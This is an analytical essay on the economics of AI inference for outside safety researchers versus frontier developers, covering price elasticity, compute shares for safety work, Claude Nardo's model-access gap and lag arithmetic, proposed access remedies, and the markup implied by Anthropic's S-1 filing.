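An outside group that spends a fixed grant on inference has an elasticity of exactly 1. Suppose a developer's is 1.5, a figure invented for illustration. Each time the price halves, the outside group gets twice as many agent-hours and the developer uses 2.8 times as many (2 to the power of 1.5), so the ratio between them grows by about 41%. After four halvings, a ratio of 120 to 1 has become 480 to 1, and the developer's budget has grown from $100 million to $400 million while the grant is still $5 million.

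A developer's elasticity is probably high, because developers have many jobs that are worth doing only when agents are cheap enough. For example, Anthropic has an automated monitor check every action its agents take on the internal platform before the action happens. If a check cost 10 cents, a billion checks a month would cost $100 million, and the company would probably check a sample instead. At a tenth of a cent, they would cost $1 million. Outside groups have such jobs too, but their grants seldom grow when they find more uses for the money.

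The developer also expects the research to pay for itself. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this will spend the savings from cheaper research on more research.

Cheaper inference may also bring developers more customers, and so more money to buy chips. Todd finds that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he had data for. Growth has since slowed at Anthropic, where revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. That would be a little over fourfold in a year, still much faster than most charitable budgets grow.

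This part of the case is plausible, but nobody has isolated the effect of price. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose while Anthropic's models were improving a great deal, and better models would have attracted more use at the same price. Revenue and investment would have raised developers' budgets anyway. So developers' use of agents is probably growing faster than outsiders' use, but it is unknown how much of the difference is due to cheaper inference. An outside group's elasticity can also exceed 1 if its funders give more because each dollar now buys more.

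A rising ratio matters most when outside groups are trying to check developers' work. Suppose that checking a result takes a tenth as many agent-hours as producing it. At a ratio of 120 to 1, an outside group that spends all its hours on checking can cover one in 12 of the developer's results. At 480 to 1, it can cover only one in 48, even though it checks sixteen times as many results as before. A group studying its own question gets the full benefit of the sixteen-fold increase, regardless of the developer's progress.

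### Diminishing returns

The main objection to the widening view is that a developer gains less and less from each additional agent. Pilz and colleagues accept that returns diminish in training. Once a model is good enough for its purpose, further improvement hardly matters and followers catch up, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. But they add that a leader near this performance ceiling may still have an advantage because it can run many more copies of its model. Their example is defence against misuse, where a company might have to find weaknesses in a lot of software quickly. Large-scale monitoring and auditing seem similar.

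People also slow the agents down. The intuition, from a discussion of a model by Thomas Kwa of METR, is that if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and the coding can't get ahead of that work, even instantaneous coding can only double their output. Agents now do some of the other work too, which raises the limit, but a limit remains as long as people have to choose the questions and judge the answers.

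Estimates of how much AI speeds up developers' staff are much smaller than the number of agents might suggest. The Decoder reports that Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March 2026 and their median estimate was a fourfold increase in output with Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model at the time. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence best guess that the staff's work sped up by a factor of about 1.55.

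Both estimates predate the 30,000 agents of August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a later and more thorough estimate, drawing on internal data and staff interviews. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR. It attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, which mostly helps human researchers and can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

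Running a very large number of agents is associated with roughly a doubling of pace, which suggests steeply diminishing returns. A group with a hundredth of the agents is therefore unlikely to be a hundred times less productive. Still, a doubling is a lot if it continues, because faster progress produces better agents, which speed up the next round. METR's evidence is about the development of more capable models, so we can't infer from it whether safety research is speeding up by as much.

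### How much of the fleet works on safety

If most of a developer's agents are making its models more capable, the total number of agents is a poor measure of its lead in safety research. About 3,600 agents in the August fleet were working on safety, if we apply the 12% safety share that Soni reported for AI-run research in July. This is a guess, because the 12% is a share of computing rather than agents and the figures come from different months. At $4 an hour each, running 3,600 agents for a year would cost about $126 million.

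That is an eighth of the headline figure but still 25 times what the outside group in the example can spend. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing than training very large models, so the amount also buys more than a small share of computing suggests. The gap is therefore smaller under the counter-argument, but it remains.

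The small share does suggest that cheaper inference may widen a different gap, between capability research and safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and it proposes ways to measure this. Until someone does, we can't rule out that a developer's safety team is falling behind the rest of its company while pulling ahead of every outside group.

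The share of developers' computing that goes to safety research can also change quickly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by having companies move computing away from capability research. In its invented example, capability research falls from 66% of the total to 20%, and most of the freed computing goes to customers. But research that adds little to capabilities, which would include safety work, starts with only 4%, so even a tenth of the freed computing would roughly double its share. An agreed slowdown, which many outside researchers want, could therefore increase developers' lead over them.

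### Developers that publish their methods

A developer's lead in agent-hours matters less if the developer publishes what its agents find. Anthropic's agents needed around 150 attempts to find a good fix for sycophancy, but someone who reads the published recipe has to train a model only once. A larger fleet produces more methods to publish, so outsiders also benefit from a developer's extra agents as long as it keeps publishing.

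Developers are less open about how they make their agents productive. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, and that the information is also commercially sensitive.

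This argument is reasonable, and perhaps correct, if the main danger is that everyone builds powerful AI too quickly. But techniques that help agents improve a model's abilities probably also help them find its faults. Anthropic's safety teams can presumably use those techniques, while an outside group has to work them out for itself and pay list price for its agents.

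## The view that access to models matters more than price

Lower prices help outside groups only if developers sell them access to the model. Cleo Nardo argued in *Model access for third-parties* (July 2026) that the larger danger for these groups is that developers will keep their best models to themselves or release them too late. On this view, a cheaper, older model is a poor substitute for the one the developer's own staff are using.

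Concern about model access predates the current models. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) discusses which parts of a model developers should open up, and to whom, with access ranging from a public chat window to the parameters. Nardo asks the narrower question of whether people outside these developers can use the best models to speed up their own work.

Nardo calls the difference between what a frontier developer's employees can use and what outsiders can use the model access gap. Outsiders here exclude the public, governments (which have their own leverage over developers) and the staff of trailing developers (who have their own models). Nardo calls a small gap model access parity, and sets the threshold at an uplift gap of 1.2. The uplift gap is 1.2 if, for example, a developer's staff work six times faster with their internal model and outsiders work five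 times faster with the public one. Below that threshold, an outsider would rather work 20% faster with their current access than switch to an insider's access.

Nardo thinks that securing parity of access might do more good than increasing the staff of outside organisations tenfold. Nardo also thinks outsiders should press for it now, because they were still fairly close to it in mid-2026 and precedents tend to last. A commenter on the post adds that developers' employees have a selfish reason to want good access for outsiders. Only one company can be in the lead when safety work matters most, so most people who now do safety research inside developers will be outside the leading one, and even the leader may restrict its best model to a small group of staff.

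### Five causes of the gap

Nardo lists five causes, starting with the one expected to be most severe:

1. Non-release. The developer never sells its best model, or supplies it only to partners such as the military.
2. Deployment lag. The developer sells the model eventually, after its staff have had it for months.
3. Safeguards. Outsiders get a model that refuses some requests, while insiders may not face the same restrictions.
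4. Cost and rate limits. Outsiders can use the model, but not as heavily as insiders do.
5. Elicitation. Insiders can train the model further on their own kind of work, and outsiders can't.

Non-release comes first mainly because of governments. Nardo expected the US government to make releases harder because of concerns about security and competitiveness, and saw perhaps a 10% chance that the models of mid-2026 would be the last that almost anyone could buy. Nardo's suggested test for "almost anyone" was whether PauseAI UK, a campaign group that wants to halt AI development, could be a customer. Nardo also thought it more likely than not that developers would keep superhuman AI researchers off the open market until they had built superintelligence.

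Nardo ranks cost fourth, despite expecting frontier prices to rise as models use more chips and those chips have more valuable alternative uses. Donations can cover high prices, but they can't buy access to a model that nobody sells. The billions that Nardo expects from philanthropy could cover the bill if developers waived their markup, and funders could protect themselves against rising prices by investing in computing early. If the money still fell short, outside groups could ask developers or governments for subsidies, and they would have a stronger case if they already had the model and could show what it did for them.

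If developers kept the markup of 6 from the earlier example, $5 billion would buy only what $833 million would buy at cost. Nardo gives no reason to expect them to give up that markup.

The order of the other causes is also debatable. Nardo ranked elicitation last because a model trained hard on a developer's own tasks should also be good at similar outside work. For groups with unusual needs, Nardo suggested writing benchmarks that developers would want to train on. Nardo ranked safeguards third, guessing that they weren't yet delaying anyone's work, but several safety researchers disputed that guess in the comments.

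### What a lag costs

The size of the lag problem depends on how fast uplift grows. Write U(t) for the uplift from the best internal model at time t, and δ for the lag. An outsider using a model that is δ months old faces a gap of

U(t) ÷ U(t − δ)

If outside groups get each model δ months after its developer does, and uplift doubles every D months, the developer's uplift is always 2^(δ/D) times theirs. With a three-month lag and a six-month doubling time, that ratio is 1.4. If a ratio of up to about 1.2 counts as parity, D must be at least 3.8 times δ. A three-month lag therefore allows parity only if uplift takes over 11 months to double, and a six-month lag only if it takes at least about 23.

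But if uplift grows faster than exponentially, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the same lag costs more every month. Nardo illustrates this with figures for software research and development:

| Date and milestone | Inside the developer | Three months behind | Six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028, automated coder | 2.8x | 2x? | 1.5x? |
| February 2029, AI better than top experts | 84x | 9x | 3.3x |
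| May 2029, superintelligence | 1,700x | 84x | 9x |

The question marks are Nardo's. In February 2029, insiders work about 9 times as fast as outsiders with a three-month lag and 25 times as fast as those with a six-month lag. By May, outsiders three months behind have the 84x speedup that insiders had in February. That is nine times their own February speed, but insiders are now 20 times as fast as they are. Even in June 2028, insiders work 1.4 times as fast as outsiders with a three-month lag, so the two groups are already not at parity.

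The figures come from the forecasting model described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the automated coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. June 2028 fits the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, who put the automated coder in mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

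Nardo expects the table to overstate the gap, because AI will often speed up outsiders' work less than it speeds up software. As a rough calculation, suppose agents can speed up only 80% of a safety project, and people do the rest at their usual pace. With the February 2029 figures, the whole project goes 4.8 times faster for an insider and 3.5 times faster for an outsider three months behind, so the gap shrinks from 9 to 1.4. If agents can speed up only half the project, the gap shrinks to 1.1, which counts as parity. With a six-month lag, the gap is still 2.1 if agents can speed up 80% of the project and 1.3 if they can speed up half. So the table's largest ratios apply only to projects that agents can do almost entirely by themselves.

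### Slower and faster forecasts

The AI Futures model's dates are also very uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the model because a single parameter can move its forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, and the lag argument depends on much the same kind of growth in uplift. If uplift instead doubled once a year, a three-month lag would leave outsiders behind by a constant factor of 1.19, which is just inside parity. Outsiders would then have more reason to worry about price.

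In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google staff work with AI to argue that the fast forecasts are wrong. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. But the analysis uses little or no data from Anthropic, which Naam says has not published enough detail.

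The evidence that AI is speeding up progress is strongest at Anthropic. After METR's November assessment of the company, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who built the AI Futures model, estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive of them had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts will arrive before 2028. If they are right, the conditions in the February 2029 row of Nardo's table could arrive more than a year early. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but thinks AI that can replace human researchers has less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027.

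Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity also give a crude direct measure of the gap. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that. If taken at face value, these figures imply that being one model behind halves productivity, a difference well beyond Nardo's threshold. The figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews, and staff may well overestimate their speed-up, as Redwood Research's much lower estimate after an earlier Anthropic survey suggests. But both polls probably exaggerate in the same direction, so the ratio between them may be more reliable than either number.

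The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The faster trend is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

### Proposed remedies

A day later, Nardo published a follow-up post on possible responses. Nardo was unenthusiastic about all of them, mostly because developers could reverse them. Nardo preferred that outside groups talk directly to developers' employees while also making the case to policymakers and the public. But goodwill won't get access for a group whose purpose is to show that a developer is being reckless.

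Nardo also liked the idea of a published access policy. Outside groups currently have to negotiate access one by one, and the negotiations could take up the months when access matters. A written policy would let them see when a developer became less generous and ask for specific changes. But the developer might adopt a bad policy and stick to it. It would also need criteria it could defend as impartial, and "groups trying to make the future go well" isn't one. The published policy could be stricter than the informal practice it replaced.

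Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed making some outsiders near-employees, with a company laptop and access to the company's Slack, building and internal models, but no shares. Bank regulators who work full-time inside the banks they supervise are a precedent. Nardo expected this arrangement to ease developers' security concerns, but to require strict confidentiality agreements and admit few people. A limit of 5% of staff would allow about 250 people at a company of 5,000, and each could probably work with only one developer.

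Parts of this have since happened. OpenAI agreed to host evaluators from four organisations, and ETV Bharat reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that embedded outside evaluators are part of Anthropic's commitment to slowing the pace of development. METR's separate assessment of Anthropic shows how the confidentiality problem can be handled. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any conclusion depended heavily on the missing material. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. All these arrangements let outsiders examine a developer, whereas Nardo mainly wants them to be able to use its models for their own research.

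Nardo thought the longest-lasting remedy would be for outside groups to buy computing power and use it as leverage. They could own a billion-dollar data centre and rent it to a developer only in exchange for access to its best internal models. If the deal fell through, they could still run experiments on the chips or rent them to someone else. The data centre would be expensive and take work to run. Nardo also worried that a supplier might break a contract for rented computing, so the groups might have to own the chips and hire their own guards. The plan would not help if the government forbade the developer to share its models.

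Kokotajlo has proposed the most radical remedy, equal public access, under which any model an employee can use must also be available to the public through an API. This is meant to stop a company from secretly using AI to build much stronger AI, and to keep power from concentrating in that company. Nardo thought this would be better than the status quo but ranked it last because it would be much harder to achieve than access for selected groups. It would make misuse easier. It might also harm the safety groups that supported it, since developers now regard them as friends and might become warier of giving them anything that looked like a concession to a public campaign.

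In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo made an earlier, milder proposal that developers give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored API access to every model still in internal use. He thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to studying those models, and accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner. He used to oppose openness because he feared it would set off a race, but changed his mind when he concluded that the race was happening anyway.

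*AI Neutrality* (2026) proposes that developers should be barred from discriminating unreasonably in price, speed or quality between similarly situated users, including their own teams. Applied strictly, this rule would restrict both the markup and the rate limits, though a developer would surely argue that a university is not situated similarly to its own engineers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, suggested reversing the gap by having the company with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could.

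If all this fails, outsiders can join a developer. Nardo considered this the best fallback, ahead of using weaker models or switching to work that AI speeds up less. Recruiting more people wouldn't be enough, because offsetting a fivefold uplift gap would take a field five times as large. But people who join a developer give up some of their neutrality and freedom to speak, and their judgment may shift towards their employer's interests. Some would refuse on principle. The field would also lose independent reviewers when it most needed them.

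### Whether developers will hold models back

Nardo's case depends on developers withholding their best models or releasing them late, but their commercial interests mostly favor prompt release. A model earns its best margins while it is at the frontier. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that every week of delay uses up part of the short period in which a developer can recover its costs. One commenter asked Nardo how companies could keep revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. Nardo replied that they might do so for a while by selling models of current quality to more customers.

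Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, that OpenAI finished the main training run of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. They say competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner. They guess that working inside a developer is now worth about as much as knowing what outsiders will know in two and a half months. This estimate covers only the value of information and explicitly excludes the benefit of using newer models. They also warn that the trend could reverse if one company got far enough ahead to stop fearing its rivals, for example because its own AI was speeding up its research.

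The events of late 2026 support both sides. Anthropic and OpenAI put stronger models on sale in November, including Fable 5.2 and, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, GPT-6.2 Astra. Nardo's statement that the most powerful models were unavailable at any price was about an earlier generation, and the fear, put at 10%, that it would be the last on general sale hasn't come true. But the gap persisted with a newer generation. The Indian Express reports that METR found three newer unreleased models at Anthropic, the oldest of which finished training in July. That model had existed for at least three months by METR's November report, which is the low end of the three-to-six-month lag Nardo predicted.

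### Price against access

Whether access matters more than price also depends on the size of the two gaps. In the earlier example, the developer had 120 times as many agent-hours as the outside group, partly because of a markup of 6. Suppose, very roughly, that the uplift gap measures how much more each of the developer's agent-hours is worth. In Nardo's June 2028 row, a three-month lag produces an uplift gap of 1.4, which raises the effective ratio to 168 to 1. Ending the lag would reduce the ratio to 120, while ending the markup would reduce it to 28. In February 2029, with an uplift gap of 9.3, the effective ratio is about 1,100 to 1, and ending the lag does more than ending the markup. On these numbers, price matters more until the uplift gap exceeds the markup. Nardo's argument therefore applies mainly to a later period, although the time to negotiate may come earlier.

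Wider access has risks that lower prices for existing models don't. A stolen access key to an unreleased model would be valuable to criminals and foreign spies. Permission to train a model further could let outsiders remove its safeguards or learn how the developer built it. The commenter who expects most safety researchers to end up outside the leading company thinks developers can manage these risks, because they will increasingly need the same protections against their own staff, and because adding outsiders equal to a fifth of the staff with access would not add much risk. That reasoning applies to a few hundred vetted researchers at a company like Anthropic, but not to Kokotajlo's 10,000, who would outnumber Anthropic's whole workforce by about two to one.

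## How much less a developer pays to run its own model

For now, the markup probably matters more to outside groups than the wait for new models. The earlier example put the markup at 6, which was a guess. Outsiders had little to check such guesses against until October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, with US regulators. An amended version, the *S-1/A-1*, followed a week later and added third-quarter results.

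### The markup in Anthropic's accounts

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025. The last row below shows the average markup, which is revenue divided by cost of revenue.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
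| Share of revenue left after serving costs | 12% | 85% |
| Average markup | 1.1 | 6.8 |

In the first half of 2026, customers paid $6.80 for every dollar that Anthropic spent on running Claude for them. A developer with this markup and 20 times the outside group's budget, as in the earlier example, gets 137 times as many agent-hours. At the 2025 markup, it would have got 23 times as many. Anthropic's revenue had grown 14-fold in a year, while the cost of serving customers had little more than doubled. This is good evidence that savings reach a developer before they reach its customers, though Anthropic may also have sold more of its capacity in 2026 and wasted less.

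Cost of revenue covers the inference that Anthropic runs for paying customers but not free access to Claude, which Tom's Hardware estimates used at most $640 million of computing in the half-year. Counting that as a serving cost would lower the markup to 5.4. Cost of revenue also excludes training, research and Anthropic's internal use, which took at least $5.93 billion and which the company books as research and development. Sales and marketing includes the fees of cloud companies that resell Claude, and after all of that spending 66% of revenue is left.

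Some analysts think the 85% margin makes the company look more profitable than it is. *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), from OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance staff, notes that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue, so Anthropic has to keep paying for new models to maintain its sales. If half of research and development (an arbitrary share, for illustration) counted as a cost of sales, about 55.5% of revenue would be left, a markup of 2.2.

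Counting training costs makes sense for an investor, who wants to know whether the business is profitable, but it matters less in a comparison with outside groups. By the time a safety researcher starts an agent, Anthropic has already trained the model, and another hour of work adds nothing to the training bill. That bill does help explain why the markup won't simply disappear. According to *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026), Anthropic still lost about four cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, after all its operating expenses, so it could afford to sell tokens at cost to a few dozen nonprofits but not to everyone.

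The markup may have changed since June. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which the company says cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. Revenue was $16.96 billion, and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) puts total computing costs at $9.9 billion, so revenue per dollar of computing was $1.71, down from $2.08 in the second quarter. The markup fell if the more expensive computing served customers, but it may not have changed if that computing went to research.

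Anthropic's recent price cuts probably didn't change this difference much either. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that lower prices and better efficiency made typical work about 40% cheaper with Opus 5.5 and about 25% cheaper with Fable 5.1 than with their predecessors, "while preserving our margins". Customers saved money, but Anthropic presumably made a similar saving on its own agents.

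### Why earlier estimates were so different

Before the filing, estimates of Anthropic's margin were much lower. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, inferred from computing data that the margin in the second quarter of 2026 was about 44%, which means prices were only about 1.8 times cost.

PitchBook most likely counted some of Anthropic's research computing as a cost of serving customers. Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue per dollar of computing in the second quarter, so about 52% of its revenue was left after it paid for all its computing, including training. That is close to PitchBook's figure and far from 85%. Someone who can see how many chips a company rents, but not what it does with them, will tend to make this mistake.

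SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, builds up a company's accounts from its products, price tiers and types of customer. In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) used this method in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* to argue that Anthropic was already selling AI to businesses profitably. Whether the forecast in their title was right depends on the definition of profit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company returned to an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Its adjusted operating income, which leaves out items such as pay in shares, was $2.5 billion.

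The 6.8 figure also comes from only one company. OpenAI has filed its own prospectus confidentially, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it won't go public this year. OpenAI's markup on GPT-6 Astra could be well above or below Anthropic's on Fable. Google designs many of its own chips, so its serving costs may be even lower.

### The cost of one research token

Anthropic's average covers all paying customers, from office workers on monthly plans to software firms that run agents overnight. Relative to their price, a safety researcher's tokens could cost the company much more or much less than that average.

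Part of the uncertainty about the markup comes from combining subscriptions with pay-per-token sales. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) reports that usage fees made up $13.1 billion of first-half revenue and subscriptions the remaining $3.2 billion. The split in computing may differ. If subscribers used a fifth of the computing, matching their share of revenue, the markup is 6.8 on both. If they used half, the markup is 2.7 on subscriptions and 11 on usage fees. In that case, an outside group that buys through the API would face a much larger markup than the average.

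The markup may also depend on the buyer's size. Grandhi reports that nearly 12,000 customers, each spending over $100,000 a year, account for 74% of first-half revenue. Large customers can often negotiate discounts. If Anthropic's large customers do, a university lab paying the published rate pays an above-average markup.

How much a developer saves also depends on the kind of work. PitchBook's (2026) report on Anthropic's prices explains that a model reads a prompt in one pass, processing all of it in parallel, but writes its answer one token at a time. For every token it writes, the chips have to fetch the whole model again from scarce, expensive memory. This is why Anthropic charges five times as much for Opus's output as for its input. Agents mostly reread text, so they cost far less per token to run than a chatbot that writes long answers. Whether the markup on rereading is also lower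 depends on how closely Anthropic's price for cached text follows its costs, which the company doesn't publish.

PitchBook adds that a developer's real cost depends on how busy its chips are. Providers group many requests together so that they fetch the model once for all of them. If a group has room for forty requests and customers have sent thirty, a safety researcher's request adds almost no cost, but if customers have sent fifty, it takes the place of a customer's request.

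### When a research token displaces a sale

Anthropic apparently does not normally have spare chip capacity. Tom's Hardware quotes the company describing its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and The Tribune quotes it as saying that "customer demand exceeds available compute". According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), Anthropic assigns this capacity wherever it is most productive. So a safety researcher may be using tokens that a customer would have bought.

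The cost to the company then depends on how often this happens. Suppose s is the serving cost of an agent-hour, r is what Anthropic would have received by selling it, and q is the share of internal hours that displace a sale:

true cost = (1 − q) · s + q · r

If an outsider pays the $4 an hour that inference cost for one agent in the August study, s is $0.58 at the average markup. Some of the $4 would have gone to resellers, whose fees came to at least $2.7 billion in the half-year, or about a sixth of revenue. That leaves $3.34 for r.

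| Share of internal hours that displace a sale | True cost of an agent-hour | Effective markup |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.58 | 6.8 |
| A quarter | $1.27 | 3.1 |
| Half | $1.96 | 2.0 |
| All | $3.34 | 1.2 |

If every hour of internal use displaces a sale, the outsider pays only about 20% more than the research costs the developer once lost sales are counted, and nearly all of the developer's price advantage disappears.

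The displaced share is probably well below 100%. A customer who meets a delay may come back an hour later and still buy. The company can also rent more chips. Suppose that chips rented at short notice cost twice as much as chips under long contracts. The factor of two is an assumption, since Anthropic says only "significantly more". The company could then spend about $1.17 to replace the hour that the safety team used, and it would keep its customer and earn the full margin on the sale. As long as more chips are available, an internal hour can't cost much more than renting a replacement.

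Whether the cost is near the list price therefore depends on whether Anthropic can get more chips, and the evidence is mixed. The company bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in a single quarter and expects to use more, so supply is not fixed. Yet it also says that demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity. Extra computing is probably available, but not always when and where the company needs it, so the true cost of an internal agent-hour probably falls in the middle rows of the table.

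An hour of computing used for safety research might displace an hour of training instead of a sale. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors it may fail to train competitive models or serve its customers adequately if it can't get enough computing or directs it badly. Outsiders can't put a price on the lost training, and the insiders who decide presumably have only rough guesses.

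### Computing that a team is given

Opportunity cost doesn't change how many agents a safety team can run on the chips it has. A team with enough computing for 1,000 agents can run them all, whether they are valued at $0.58 or $3.34 an hour. The higher figure matters when managers decide how much computing the team should have.

A researcher on the team may not notice the price at all. Companies that share out computing internally generally give each team an allotment. The team can use it to run another audit without paying a bill or persuading a funder, though it gives up the chance to run some other experiment. If the team needs more than its allotment, it can't simply spend more money and has to convince a manager that its work should displace someone else's.

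An outside group, by contrast, pays for every token but can buy more whenever it has the money. This probably affects the style of research as much as the quantity. A developer's team with an unused allotment can start fifty agents on a vague hunch. A nonprofit with a $50,000 grant will think harder about the prompt, try a small model first, and stop the run if early results look poor. The careful approach wastes less, but it can miss some discoveries that come from testing vague hunches.

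In the sample week from July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research. If the same share applied to all of the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of the year, safety work received about $360 million of computing in those six months. An outside group would pay about $2.4 billion to buy the same amount as tokens at the average markup. Both figures are rough, because the $5.93 billion includes ordinary office use of Claude, and much safety computing goes into training models, which nobody buys by the token.

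*Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the value of Anthropic's internal Claude use, at customer prices, first exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. That value rose more than 250-fold between January and September. The uses include running experiments and automating evaluations and safety audits. If managers had charged teams the full price, they would hardly have let usage grow that fast unless they thought nearly all of it was worth the money. Anthropic tells investors that this use is worthwhile, because each version of Claude helps to build the next. That reasoning favours work that improves the models, so safety audits may find it harder to compete for computing when it is scarce.

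### What lowers an outside group's bill

Outside groups can bring their price closer to the developer's cost, mainly through prompt caching, a discount on text that the model has recently processed. An agent might take forty steps in an hour, reading 5,000 tokens of new material, such as a program's output, and writing 1,500 at each step. It also rereads everything that came before, which amounts to about 250,000 tokens by the last step. Over the hour it rereads about 5 million tokens, reads 200,000 new ones and writes 60,000.

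At the prices for Opus 5.5, with stored text at 10% of the input price (the top of Anthropic's range), the bill is:

| | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old text reread | 5.07 million | $20.28 | $2.03 |
| New text read | 0.20 million | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Text written | 0.06 million | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Total | | $22.28 | $4.03 |

The token counts are invented so that the total with caching comes out near the $4 in the August study. The total without caching is close to the $22 of the nine-agent experiment only by coincidence, because that bill also included training. Caching cuts this agent's bill by over 80%, but a group that sets up its software badly can lose the saving without noticing. Developers keep stored text only for a limited time, so an agent that waits half an hour for a training run may have to pay the full price to read its history again. The same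 happens if the software rewrites the beginning of the conversation to shorten it.

Batch processing halves the price of work that can wait. It suits jobs made up of independent requests, such as marking 10,000 finished transcripts or writing 500 test scenarios. It works poorly for agents, because each step depends on the answer to the last. If every answer took half an hour, a forty-step task would take twenty hours. Auditors can still save money by running the conversations at normal speed and marking the transcripts in a batch.

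Flat-rate subscriptions can be cheaper still. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee for a set amount of use, and the developer makes money if most subscribers use less than their allowance. At the average markup, a $200 plan covers its serving cost until the subscriber has used about $1,370 of tokens at API prices. According to one report of unclear origin, such a plan can yield about $14,000 of tokens at those prices. Serving that much would cost the developer around $2,000, ten times what it collected. The subscriber would get about 3,500 of the agent-hours that cost $4 through the API, enough to run nearly five agents day and night. Each hour would cost the subscriber about six cents, well below the developer's own serving cost.

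If the figure is roughly right, subscriptions are the best value available to a small group, but the group can't build a research programme on them. A developer can tighten the limits whenever heavy users become too expensive, and it sells each plan for one person's use. An experiment that needs a hundred agents for a month would take about twenty plans, and the developer would probably object if it noticed. Many experiments also require control over the exact text the model receives, which a subscription may not allow.

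Research credits, which pay for API use, avoid these problems. At $4 an agent-hour, the $1,000 in credits that Anthropic has given some researchers buys 250 hours. Those credits cost Anthropic about $150 in computing if it has chips to spare, but over $800 if it is short of computing and the tokens displace sales.

Anthropic may also pay for some outside research by matching its staff's charitable donations. Rijo reports that the third-quarter loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for the matching programme. If some of that money reaches safety nonprofits and they spend it on Claude, Anthropic would get it back as revenue and, at its first-half margin, keep 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs. Such a gift would cost the company about as little as research credits of the same value.

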